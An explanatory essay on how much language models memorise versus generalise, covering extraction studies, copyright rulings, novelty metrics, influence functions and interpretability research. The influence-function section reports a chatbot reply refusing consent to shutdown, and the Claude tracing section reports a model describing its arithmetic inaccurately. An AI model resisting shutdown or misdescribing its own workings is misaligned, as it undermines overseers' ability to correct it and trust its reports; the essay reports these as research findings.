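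Some output falls between copying and new writing. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, its output described a pale shape between the trees and a tall, gaunt shadow, as the book does, but in different words. They rightly did not count this as extraction. But it suggests that a model can store what happens in a scene without being able to reproduce the text, and tests for verbatim copying don't detect this.

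*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) gave three commercial models further training, tested them on 81 books, and reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book, a more alarming but much less reliable figure. Cooper objects that the figure counts matches of only five words, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, which supplied names, events and some of the wording.

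A long match is much less likely to happen by chance than a short one, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a summary of the book narrows each next word to three equally likely choices. A model with no memory of the book would then match a given run of five words once in 3⁵ = 243 attempts, so it would have about a one in three chance of at least one match in 100 attempts. It would match a run of 37 words about once in 450 quadrillion attempts.

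The study did not test its method on books that the models could not have seen. In a different check, GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after further training on artificial stories instead of real books. The study called the results of this check "near-zero extraction". Cooper replies that this is inconsistent, because the same score in the main results would count as extracting a fifth of a book. Cooper accepts the study's long matches, some of them hundreds of words, as real extraction. Further training can bring out memorised text, but the 85–90% figure is not good evidence that the models had stored nearly whole books.

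### How much a model has room for

Extraction sets a minimum on what a model has stored, while estimates of capacity set a maximum. Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training small networks on random tokens, which a network could predict only by storing them. Each token was one of 2,048 equally likely symbols and so carried 11 bits of information, or 704 bits for a sequence of 64 tokens. As the team trained networks on more sequences, the amount a network stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with a million parameters can store about 5,100 such sequences.

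Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. If the same rate applies to it, then

capacity = 8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits

capacity per training token = 28.8 billion ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.002 bits

Storing ordinary text takes far more than that. If a model's general knowledge of language narrows the next token to ten equally likely options, the model needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to record which one came next. At that rate, its whole capacity would hold about 8.7 billion tokens, or 0.06% of the training text, so it can't have stored most of that text word for word.

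Yet 8.7 billion tokens is enough for about 87,000 books the length of the first *Harry Potter* book, which has roughly 100,000 tokens, if the model stored nothing else. A model can therefore contain entire novels and still have stored almost none of its training text.

The figure of 3.6 bits is uncertain. Morris and colleagues measured it on networks with at most 20 million parameters, 1/400 as many as the model in the example. Those networks also saw the same data many times, while a large model sees most of its training text only once or a few times. Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li of about 2 bits per parameter, from experiments with invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) got about 0.8 bits when networks had to memorise random labels. The true limit could also be higher than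 3.6, because training may not find the most efficient way to store data.

The main conclusion still holds. Computers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. Even if all 16 bits held training text, the model in the example would have less than 0.009 bits per token.

The estimate doesn't show which passages a model stores. A model could average 0.002 bits per token by storing a few passages completely and nothing from nearly all the others, which is roughly what the book experiments found. Duplicates also complicate the average, because a model needs to store a passage only once, however many copies there are.

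This arithmetic is also no evidence against models storing the gist of a text, since a summary takes up much less room than the original, as does the method behind a worked solution. It is therefore strong evidence against the view that models copy everything, but hardly any evidence against the retrieval claim.

Morris and colleagues also found that a model can complete a passage from its training text without having memorized it. When they trained models on enough real text, with duplicates carefully removed, the models completed passages from that text about as often as passages they had never seen. Those completions came from general knowledge of language. Such knowledge can't explain how models reproduce long stretches of books, since no model could work out 6,000 words of a novel that wasn't in its training data.

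### What courts have made of memorisation

Courts have had to decide whether a model that can reproduce a text contains a copy of it. On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled that it does. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics almost word for word when simply asked for them. The court treated the lyrics stored in the parameters as copies, even though they exist there only as numbers.

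OpenAI had argued that its models reflect statistical patterns, that users are responsible for what they ask for, and that it was covered by an exception in EU law for the automated analysis of text. The court rejected these arguments and held that the exception covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies inside a model, as Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains. OpenAI has appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the ruling misunderstands how the models work, because they don't store copies of their training data that anyone could simply retrieve.

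That fairly describes how models treat most of their training text, but it is hard to reconcile with a model that produces a 304-page book from its first few words. The Munich court took the same approach in 2026, when it ordered the music-generation company Suno to pay damages in another case brought by GEMA (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music as numbers and loses some detail (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026).

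A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator, Stable Diffusion, in Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI. The judge held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained or stored the work, and that this model had not, according to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*. She did not have to decide whether training the model infringed copyright in Britain, because Getty had dropped that claim after failing to show that any of the training took place there. Getty had also dropped its claim about the model's output (Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*). The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

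In 2025, American courts ruled in cases against Anthropic and Meta that training on books can be "fair use", a defence that allows some copying without permission. Ahmed and colleagues note that in both cases the authors who sued had failed to show that the models could output substantial parts of their books. Cooper and colleagues could recover less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, one of the books at issue, from any model, so there was probably little such output to find for that book.

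The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and made verbatim output a central part of its case, attaching 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long stretches of its articles. OpenAI replied in January 2024 that regurgitation was "a rare bug" it was working to eliminate, and that the newspaper seemed to have manipulated its prompts. In September 2026, the US Justice Department backed OpenAI's argument that training on the articles is fair use (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case*, 2026). The case was still undecided on 2 November 2026, when publishers claiming rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a ruling (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

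Memorisation is "rare" when averaged over random passages, but some models have memorised the most popular books almost completely. Calling it a "bug" is also doubtful, because storing a passage that keeps recurring in the training data is an effective way to lower the training penalty.

### From memorised passages to typical output

Extraction proves that a model has stored a particular passage, but it doesn't measure how often the model copies in ordinary use, because researchers choose their prompts to bring out stored text. A 50% chance of reproducing the next lines of *Harry Potter* applies only when the prompt contains the lines before them, and few users type those in. Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT produced training text about 150 times as often under their attack as it did in ordinary use.

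A failed attempt to extract a passage also doesn't prove that the model hasn't stored it. A longer prompt might have recovered it, as happened with much of *Beloved*, and ChatGPT seemed to have memorised little until researchers found a better test. To find out how much of a model's ordinary output is copied, researchers have to instead collect its responses to everyday requests and search for them in existing text.

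## How much of a model's ordinary output is new

Searching the training data for a whole response would rarely find a match, because almost any paragraph differs somewhere from every earlier one. Researchers therefore break the response into n-grams and count how many do not appear in the training data. The result depends so heavily on n that it means little without the same count for new human writing.

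### Counting new word sequences

The novelty of a text at length n is

novelty(n) = n-grams in the text that the training data lacks ÷ all n-grams in the text

Suppose a model trained on a small collection of text writes "The dentist apologised to the angry swan". The sentence has six bigrams. If the collection contains all of them except "angry swan", novelty at n = 2 is 1/6, or 17%. The sentence also has three 5-grams. If the collection contains "the dentist apologised to the" but not the other two, novelty at n = 5 is 2/3, or 67%. Novelty also rises with n in human writing, because people constantly reuse familiar pairs of words but seldom repeat a run of ten.

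In 2021, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues used a set of tests called RAVEN to compare the novelty of text from several models, including GPT-2, with that of human text held back from training. The models' text was clearly less novel than the human text over short stretches, but at least as novel in larger structures, such as the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. GPT-2's new text was usually grammatical, though it fairly often contradicted itself. The models also sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words, which an average novelty score would not show.

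William Merrill and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in 2024. They built an index that can look up runs of words of any length, and used it on Pythia, a family of models with public training data. The models' text was less novel than human text for runs of more than four words, and more novel for shorter runs. Larger models wrote less novel text, and so did models that had to choose from a shorter list of likely tokens, as in top-k sampling. A result from one model and sampling method therefore needn't hold for another, which may explain part of the disagreement with RAVEN.

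High novelty alone doesn't make a text good, since a program that picks words at random would score higher on it than a novelist. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) therefore uses the harmonic mean of n-gram novelty and a quality rating. A text with a novelty of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18.

Expert writers often do not find an expression creative even when it is counted as new. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, collected 8,618 judgements from such writers on human and AI-written text. About 91% of the expressions in the most novel quarter did not strike the writers as creative. In text from open-source models, but not in human text, more novel expressions also tended to fit their context less well, so some of the expressions counted as new may be mistakes.

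### Rebuilding a text from the web

The sentence about the dentist looks less original if we count words instead of 5-grams. Five of its seven words lie inside a run that the collection contains, so only 2/7, or 29%, count as new. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) calculate this share for a range of minimum run lengths and add up the results to get a "Creativity Index". A low score means someone could assemble much of the text from long pieces of existing writing.

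"AI as Humanity's Salieri" gave GPT-3, ChatGPT and three open models the opening sentence of a novel, poem or speech and asked for a continuation. It then searched about 900 million web documents for matches, giving higher scores to texts with fewer matches. It excluded documents that copied or quoted the human texts, because those texts would otherwise have scored zero. The human authors scored 52% higher than the models on novels, 31% higher on poems and 115% higher on speeches. When close paraphrases also counted as matches, the gap on novels grew to about 103%, so the models' lower scores were not only due to stock phrases. On average, 13 web documents were enough to supply half the words of a machine text, while a human text required 41.

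The human writers were mostly professionals, and the speeches were famous, so the results don't show how models compare with an average person. The models are also old. GPT-4 had trained on text newer than the web collection, so the team compared its writing with text by other recent models instead. People scored 30% higher than GPT-4 on that test too, but it measures how much GPT-4 writes like other models rather than how much it takes from its training data.

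Post-training seems to cause some of the sameness. After training on human ratings, models scored 30% lower than they had before it, but only 9% lower when paraphrases counted as matches. The training apparently narrowed their wording more than their content. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) describes a model-written book in which "despite these challenges" appears 16 times and "I began to" more than 50 times. This is evidence of a repetitive style, but the paper compares the book with human writing, not with training data, so it doesn't show where the phrases came from.

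### Everyday requests

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues tested models under conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 harmless requests for text such as travel blog posts, tutorials and film reviews. They searched 10 terabytes of web text for matches to the models' output of at least 50 characters, or roughly nine words, and discounted anything a model had copied from the prompt. Such matches made up 7% to 15% of the output, depending on the model. The rates were similar in about 73,000 real conversations with older models.

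Some of these matches are distinctive, such as Claude 3 Opus's "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which only a handful of web pages contain. Others are phrases that anyone might use, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". To separate memory from common phrasing, the team asked for news articles about events before and after the models' training ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. The models couldn't have memorised reports of the later events, so much of that overlap probably came from the stock phrases of journalism.

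The amount of overlap varied widely with the type of request. Encyclopedia articles had an average overlap of over 27%, while half of the short stories written for prompts from a Reddit forum had no match. About 2.5% of responses contained a match of 100 characters, but only about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, but most of the longest matches contained computer code. OpenAI has called regurgitation "a rare bug", which is fair for passages of around 1,000 characters but misleading for runs of nine words.

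People doing the same kinds of writing had less overlap. The median was zero for human stories, explanations and film reviews. The human reviews still averaged over 7%, because a few reviewers had copied almost everything. Of 135 reviews with an overlap of at least 80%, 101 repeated older reviews on the same site and 21 repeated reviews from other websites. The models, by contrast, copied a little in a large share of what they wrote.

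Telling Meta's Llama 3.1 models not to reproduce existing text cut their average overlap with such text from about 16% to about 6%. Much of their copying was therefore avoidable. The instruction did not eliminate the rare long copies, some of which still ran to 600 or 700 characters.

All these percentages are minimums, because the web text ended in March 2022 and the companies keep their actual training data secret. The Allen Institute for AI avoids this problem by publishing the training data for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of that data. For each position in a response, the tool finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. It keeps the runs least likely to occur by chance, based on how common their words are, and displays the documents that contain them. This takes about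 four and a half seconds.

In one example, OLMo solved a problem from the 2024 AIME. The tool found one line of the model's working, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, word for word in the post-training data. This is weak evidence that the model retrieved its solution, because the same line would be useful in many problems and the model still had to work out that this one called for it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of the output.

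Exact matching can also miss real copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code that was identical to its source except for changed names. For snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than another method at identifying the true source, because each changed name broke the exact match into shorter pieces.

### Which documents shape an answer

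A training document can influence an answer without sharing any of its words. The obvious way to measure this would be to train the model again without the document and see how the answer changes, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect from the finished model. The influence of a document z on an answer is

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

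Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f for the logarithm of the answer's probability, and L for the training penalty on the document. The symbol ∇ means the slope with respect to each parameter. H measures how sharply the penalty on the whole training set curves, and so how strongly the rest of the data limits a change in the parameters.

In a model with only one parameter, if f has a slope of 2, the document's penalty has a slope of −3, and H is 10, the influence is −2 × 1/10 × −3 = 0.6. The result is positive, so giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more probable. A real model has billions of slopes and an H too large to compute exactly, so researchers have to approximate it.

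Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Influence was usually spread over many passages, which suggests that typical outputs do not come from memorising a handful of them. The researchers also examined a reply in which a chatbot refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages had only words such as "continue" and "existing" in common with the reply, and one passage was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential passages included a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal is reluctant to part from its crew, and a story about a man close to dying of thirst.

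The larger model had apparently picked up a theme, and word matching would have missed that connection. But a reply that draws on stories about reluctant computers is still a kind of imitation, as Grosse and colleagues say of such role-playing in general. They also found, surprisingly, that a passage had almost no influence if it mentioned the things in the answer before the things in the question, even when the content was the same.

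*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to compare how models answer factual and mathematical questions. The researchers asked two Cohere models 40 factual questions each, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. For every question, they ranked the same 5 million passages of training text by their influence on the model's response and searched the top 500 for the answer.

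| Finding | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 passages | 55% | 30% |
| Answers to mathematical questions in the top 500 | found twice | never found |
| Slope questions with the method in the top 100 passages | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

A slope is the difference in height divided by the horizontal distance, (y₂ − y₁) ÷ (x₂ − x₁), and the influential passages gave this method as a formula or as computer code. A passage that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Factual questions mostly shared no such passages. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the 5 million passages contained answers to individual steps, but those answers had little influence.

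This is good evidence that the models did not look up the answers to their sums. It is weaker evidence against the retrieval claim, which also covers adapting a solved problem, because many of the influential passages worked through similar sums with different numbers. The questions were also very easy, and a defender of the claim would expect the models to depend more on particular solutions when the problems are hard.

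Ruis and colleagues consider whether the models instead relied on rare documents that their sample of the training data missed. They think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. In the larger model, influence was more concentrated in the top passages for mathematics than for facts. This result does not fully fit their account, though they say it may be noise.

The method is in dispute. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that it performed poorly in most tests, partly because a change in a model's parameters doesn't always produce a corresponding change in its behaviour. Ruis and colleagues had partly tested the method by removing the passages it rated influential and training again. Accuracy fell more than when they removed random passages. But they used a small set of later training examples, and nobody could repeat the check on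 the full pretraining data.

### New wording for old ideas

The main objection to counting new phrases is that a new phrase can express an old idea. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents contained plagiarized ideas and to search for the sources. Of the documents, 36 were proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for the study, and 14 were examples that earlier studies had published to show what AI could do.

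They found that 24% of the documents either matched an existing method step by step or took a significant part of their method from two or three earlier papers without credit. The earlier papers' authors confirmed these cases. The share rises to 36% if cases whose authors could not be reached are included. In one of the published examples, a "resonance graph" was what an earlier paper had called a "weighted adjacency matrix", and the rest of the method matched too. Reviewers in the original study had missed this. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin didn't identify the source in any of the confirmed cases.

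Telling experts to assume plagiarism probably made them more likely to find it, and source authors lowered four of the scores by two or more points on a five-point scale. The experts also had limited time, so they may have missed some sources. The larger weakness is that they did not examine human proposals in the same way. They judged only two of the 50 documents completely original, but a suspicious expert might also find few completely original proposals by doctoral students.

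It is also unclear how much of the borrowing came from training, because the program that produced the 36 new proposals first searched for related papers and included them in the model's prompt. Either way, an n-gram count would classify an old method under new names as new. The borrowing is therefore poor evidence for the copying claim, which concerns wording, and better evidence for the retrieval claim that models often adapt existing solutions.

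*GENIE* (2026) tries to measure directly how new a text's content is. It extracts features of the text by answering questions about it, then checks how unusual those features are within a chosen set of other texts. Rewording a story hardly changes its score. The tests covered only creative writing. The method also needs a lot of computing power, so comparing a response with trillions of tokens of training text would be very expensive.

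### What would settle the recombination claim

As the first section explains, neither overlap with training text nor new wording can alone show whether a model only recombines its training data. A fairer test would compare the model's output with new human writing and with the output of a program that does only recombine, such as a large n-gram table built from the same training data. If the model and the table produced equally novel text, but only the model stayed on topic and did arithmetic correctly, the frequencies in the table could not explain the difference.

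The claim is about frequencies, so testing it also requires comparing probabilities. Merrill and colleagues found that models predict the end of an n-gram better when it is more frequent in the training data. Lu and colleagues cite work by Timothy Nguyen in which n-gram rules matched transformers' predictions more than 70% of the time. Some of this agreement is not evidence for the claim, because any good predictor of English will agree with the counts on easy words. The disagreements also accumulate over longer text. If each word had a 70% chance of following the rules, independently of the others, only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of ten-word runs would follow them throughout.

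Sums in base 9 could provide a sharper test, since the base-10 answer is probably more common in ordinary text. To be certain, researchers would need to count how often each answer follows similar text in the training data and check which one the model gives as the imbalance grows. They can do this for open models such as OLMo and Pythia, but not for the leading commercial models.

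## What has been found inside the models

Comparing a model's output with its training data does not show how the model produced that output. Anyone who has the model's parameters can also examine the computation itself, because they can read every intermediate number. If language models only joined fragments of text according to how often they occur together, researchers should find little inside them except associations between words. They have found more than that in several networks, though often less than a complete rule or a reliable map.

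### Reading a network's activity and changing it

A transformer works in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token. These numbers are the network's internal activity. Researchers test whether the activity contains a given piece of information by recording the numbers for many inputs and training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the information from them. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activity contains that information.

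A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied a network trained on the board game Othello and, as a control, also trained probes on an untrained network with random parameters. The control probes got about 26% of the squares wrong, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty". They were reading real information about the game, which had passed through the network from the input.

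The second method is to change some of the network's internal numbers partway through a computation and let the network finish. Suppose a probe indicates that certain numbers stand for a black disc on one square. If researchers change those numbers to stand for a white disc, and the network's predicted moves change to match, then the network was using those numbers. A random change of the same size serves as a control, since any large disturbance can alter the output.

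Some well-known evidence comes only from reading the numbers inside models, without changing them. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) compared the numbers that 21 models assign to common English words with numbers computed from Wikidata, a large database of facts. The researchers fitted a conversion from one set to the other on 16,000 words and tested it on 4,000 more. For the best model, the right entry was among the 50 nearest candidates for over 60% of the new words, against 1.25% by chance, and larger models generally did better. Christiansen and colleagues think this settles whether models form human-like concepts, but word statistics alone could produce much of this structure, because words that appear in similar sentences tend to get similar numbers. The result also doesn't show what the models do with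 the structure, because the researchers didn't change anything inside them.

### Addition on a circle

The most completely explained network is a tiny one-layer transformer. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs.

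The network soon got all its training pairs right and most of the others wrong, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the network had learned. It resembles reading a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The network gives each number a an angle, wa, where

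w = 2πk / 113

and k is a whole number that sets how many times the angle goes round the circle as a counts up from 0 to 113. The network represents a by the cosine and sine of its angle, and does the same for b. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This gives it the position of a + b on the circle. Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

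cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here that happens only when a + b − c is 0 or a multiple of 113, that is, when c is the right answer. For 100 + 50 and c = 37, the difference is 113, so the angle is k full turns and the score is 1.

With k = 1, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer, 37, which would score 1. The network avoids near ties by adding the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

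The team tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while removing all the other frequencies made them slightly better. When the team removed the ten components of the activity that carry the five cosines and five sines, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

Because the team knew the method, they could also watch it develop. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Over the next 8,000, it built the circle method, while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. It then lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. Training penalised large parameters, and without this penalty or something similar the network never generalised. This fits the argument that a need for economy favours learning rules over memorising answers.

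A table of fragments would have no entry for the roughly 8,900 pairs left out of training, so recombination can't explain the network's answers to them. This shows that training a transformer on examples can produce a general method, but not how often that happens in a model trained on the web, which is trained on most of its text only a few times and has many other things to learn. Even on this one task, the method depends on the details of training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms.

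### A game board that the network never saw

The Othello experiment by Li and colleagues is a little closer to language. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The team wrote each game as a list of squares, such as C5 or E3, and trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next square. They did not give it the rules or any information about the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to C5.

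After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time on the normal test games.

Legal moves depend on the discs' colours, which keep changing, so the list of moves doesn't directly show what those colours are. A probe could still read the contents of the squares from the trained network's activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. The team then edited the activity so that the probe read one disc as a different colour, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit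 had made no difference.

Half of the tests used boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, so the network can't have recalled the answers for them from similar games. It did at least as well on these boards, with 0.06 errors on average.

Li and colleagues could read the board well only with a fairly complex probe, which raised the worry that the probe was working out part of the board itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a complex probe had been needed because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. They could read the board in those terms with a much simpler probe, and change what the network had recorded by simple addition and subtraction on its activity. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting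 the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven other models trained on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, also appear to learn the layout of the board.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) denied that a language model's text is grounded in "any model of the world". The equivalent claim about a network trained only on Othello games is false, because the network keeps an internal record of the discs on the board. A critic can fairly answer that a board with 64 squares and fixed rules is much simpler than the world people talk about, and that a record of discs doesn't settle whether a system can mean anything by its words.

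Researchers also disagree about how the network keeps track of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the network uses many separate rules of thumb instead of one simple procedure. The two findings are compatible, since a network could work out a board correctly using many narrow rules, but they suggest different things about how well it would handle an unusual game.

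### Tracing steps in a commercial model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Unlike the previous two networks, it was trained on ordinary language. A single number inside such a model is usually involved in many unrelated tasks, which makes it hard to interpret, so the team trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million "features". Each feature is active only occasionally and often corresponds to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The team traced which features influenced which others for a given prompt, then checked their findings by strengthening or suppressing those features in the real model.

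Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin". Tracing showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used the state as an intermediate step and did not rely only on an association between the two cities, although the team also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin operating at the same time.

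In another test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" at that point changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When the team inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. Anthropic says that before the tests, the researchers had guessed that the model wrote rhyming lines word by word without much forethought.

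The model may well have found the candidate words by association, since carrots and rabbits often appear together. But a table that chooses each word from the previous few cannot build a line towards a later word. The team found such features in only about half of the poems it examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or the method sometimes fails to detect planning.

Some features also work across languages. When the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same features each time. The team then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the correct language in all three cases. Counts of which French words follow each other would not explain why features taken from an English prompt work in French. The edit was forceful, though, because the team set the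 new features to six times their normal strength.

Researchers found that a model adds numbers using parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the last digits, and has a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and favours answers ending in 5. Of the numbers near 92 (88 to 97), only 95 ends in 5, so the two paths together give the right answer.

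The feature for 6 and 9 also became active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In one citation, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model could have memorised the citation, but it evidently calculated at least the last digit of the year, which is good evidence against recombination in this instance.

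When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the method taught in schools, which is to add the units, carry the 1 and add the tens. The tracing showed no sign of that method. The model's explanation was apparently much closer to repeating its training data than its arithmetic was.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The substitute copies the model imperfectly and leaves out the attention mechanism, which controls what information moves between tokens. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's parameters, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the same model.

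### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a less flattering conclusion about arithmetic in four models that anyone can download, including two versions of Llama 3. The models had to answer short questions such as "226 − 68 =" without written working. The researchers swapped parts of the models' internal activity between questions to find out which parts mattered. In the main model they studied, they narrowed these down to about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each layer of the second half. A neuron is a single unit that becomes more or less active depending on the input.

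Most of these neurons follow a crude rule. One becomes active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more probable. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers lies in a certain range. No single neuron gets 226 − 68 right, but their combined effects make 158 the most probable answer. The team matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind.

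To test the account, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on questions where that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other questions. If several rules support each answer, the model should still answer many questions correctly without one of them. Switching off the neurons for several of the relevant rules at once reduced accuracy much more.

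This system makes mistakes that a proper algorithm wouldn't. Slightly more neurons applied, on average, to the questions the model got wrong, but their combined push towards the right answer was a little weaker. The team had expected to find that too few rules applied to those questions. They also didn't see a change like the one in the modular addition network. In Pythia, whose developers saved copies of it during training, the partial rules already accounted for most of its performance at the earliest stage when it did arithmetic well, and no better method replaced them.

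Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". The rules are much broader than stored sums. A single neuron helps with every subtraction whose answer is between 150 and 180, and there are about 26,000 of these among whole numbers up to 1,000. But the rules are tied to base 10, and those about last digits often give wrong answers in base 9. If GPT-4 adds in a similar way, that would help explain its poor scores in base 9, though nobody outside OpenAI can inspect it to check.

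The study differs from Anthropic's account partly in emphasis. "The sum is near 92" is also a partial rule, and combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit gives the right answer whenever the estimate is close enough. The study also has two limits that matter for newer models. The models it tested treat a number such as 226 as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues say that a model that reads separate digits might work differently. A reasoning model can also write out the column method step by step, so that each step is a sum small enough for partial rules to get right.

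### A street map, coherent or not

The sharpest dispute about internal models concerns transformers that Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained on taxi routes through Manhattan for *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Each route was written as a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". The next turn the models predicted was legal nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route.

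Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are weak evidence that a model has an accurate map. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time. They therefore used a stricter test, which checks whether a model treats two routes that end at the same corner alike. A model with an accurate map should do so, because both routes allow exactly the same continuations.

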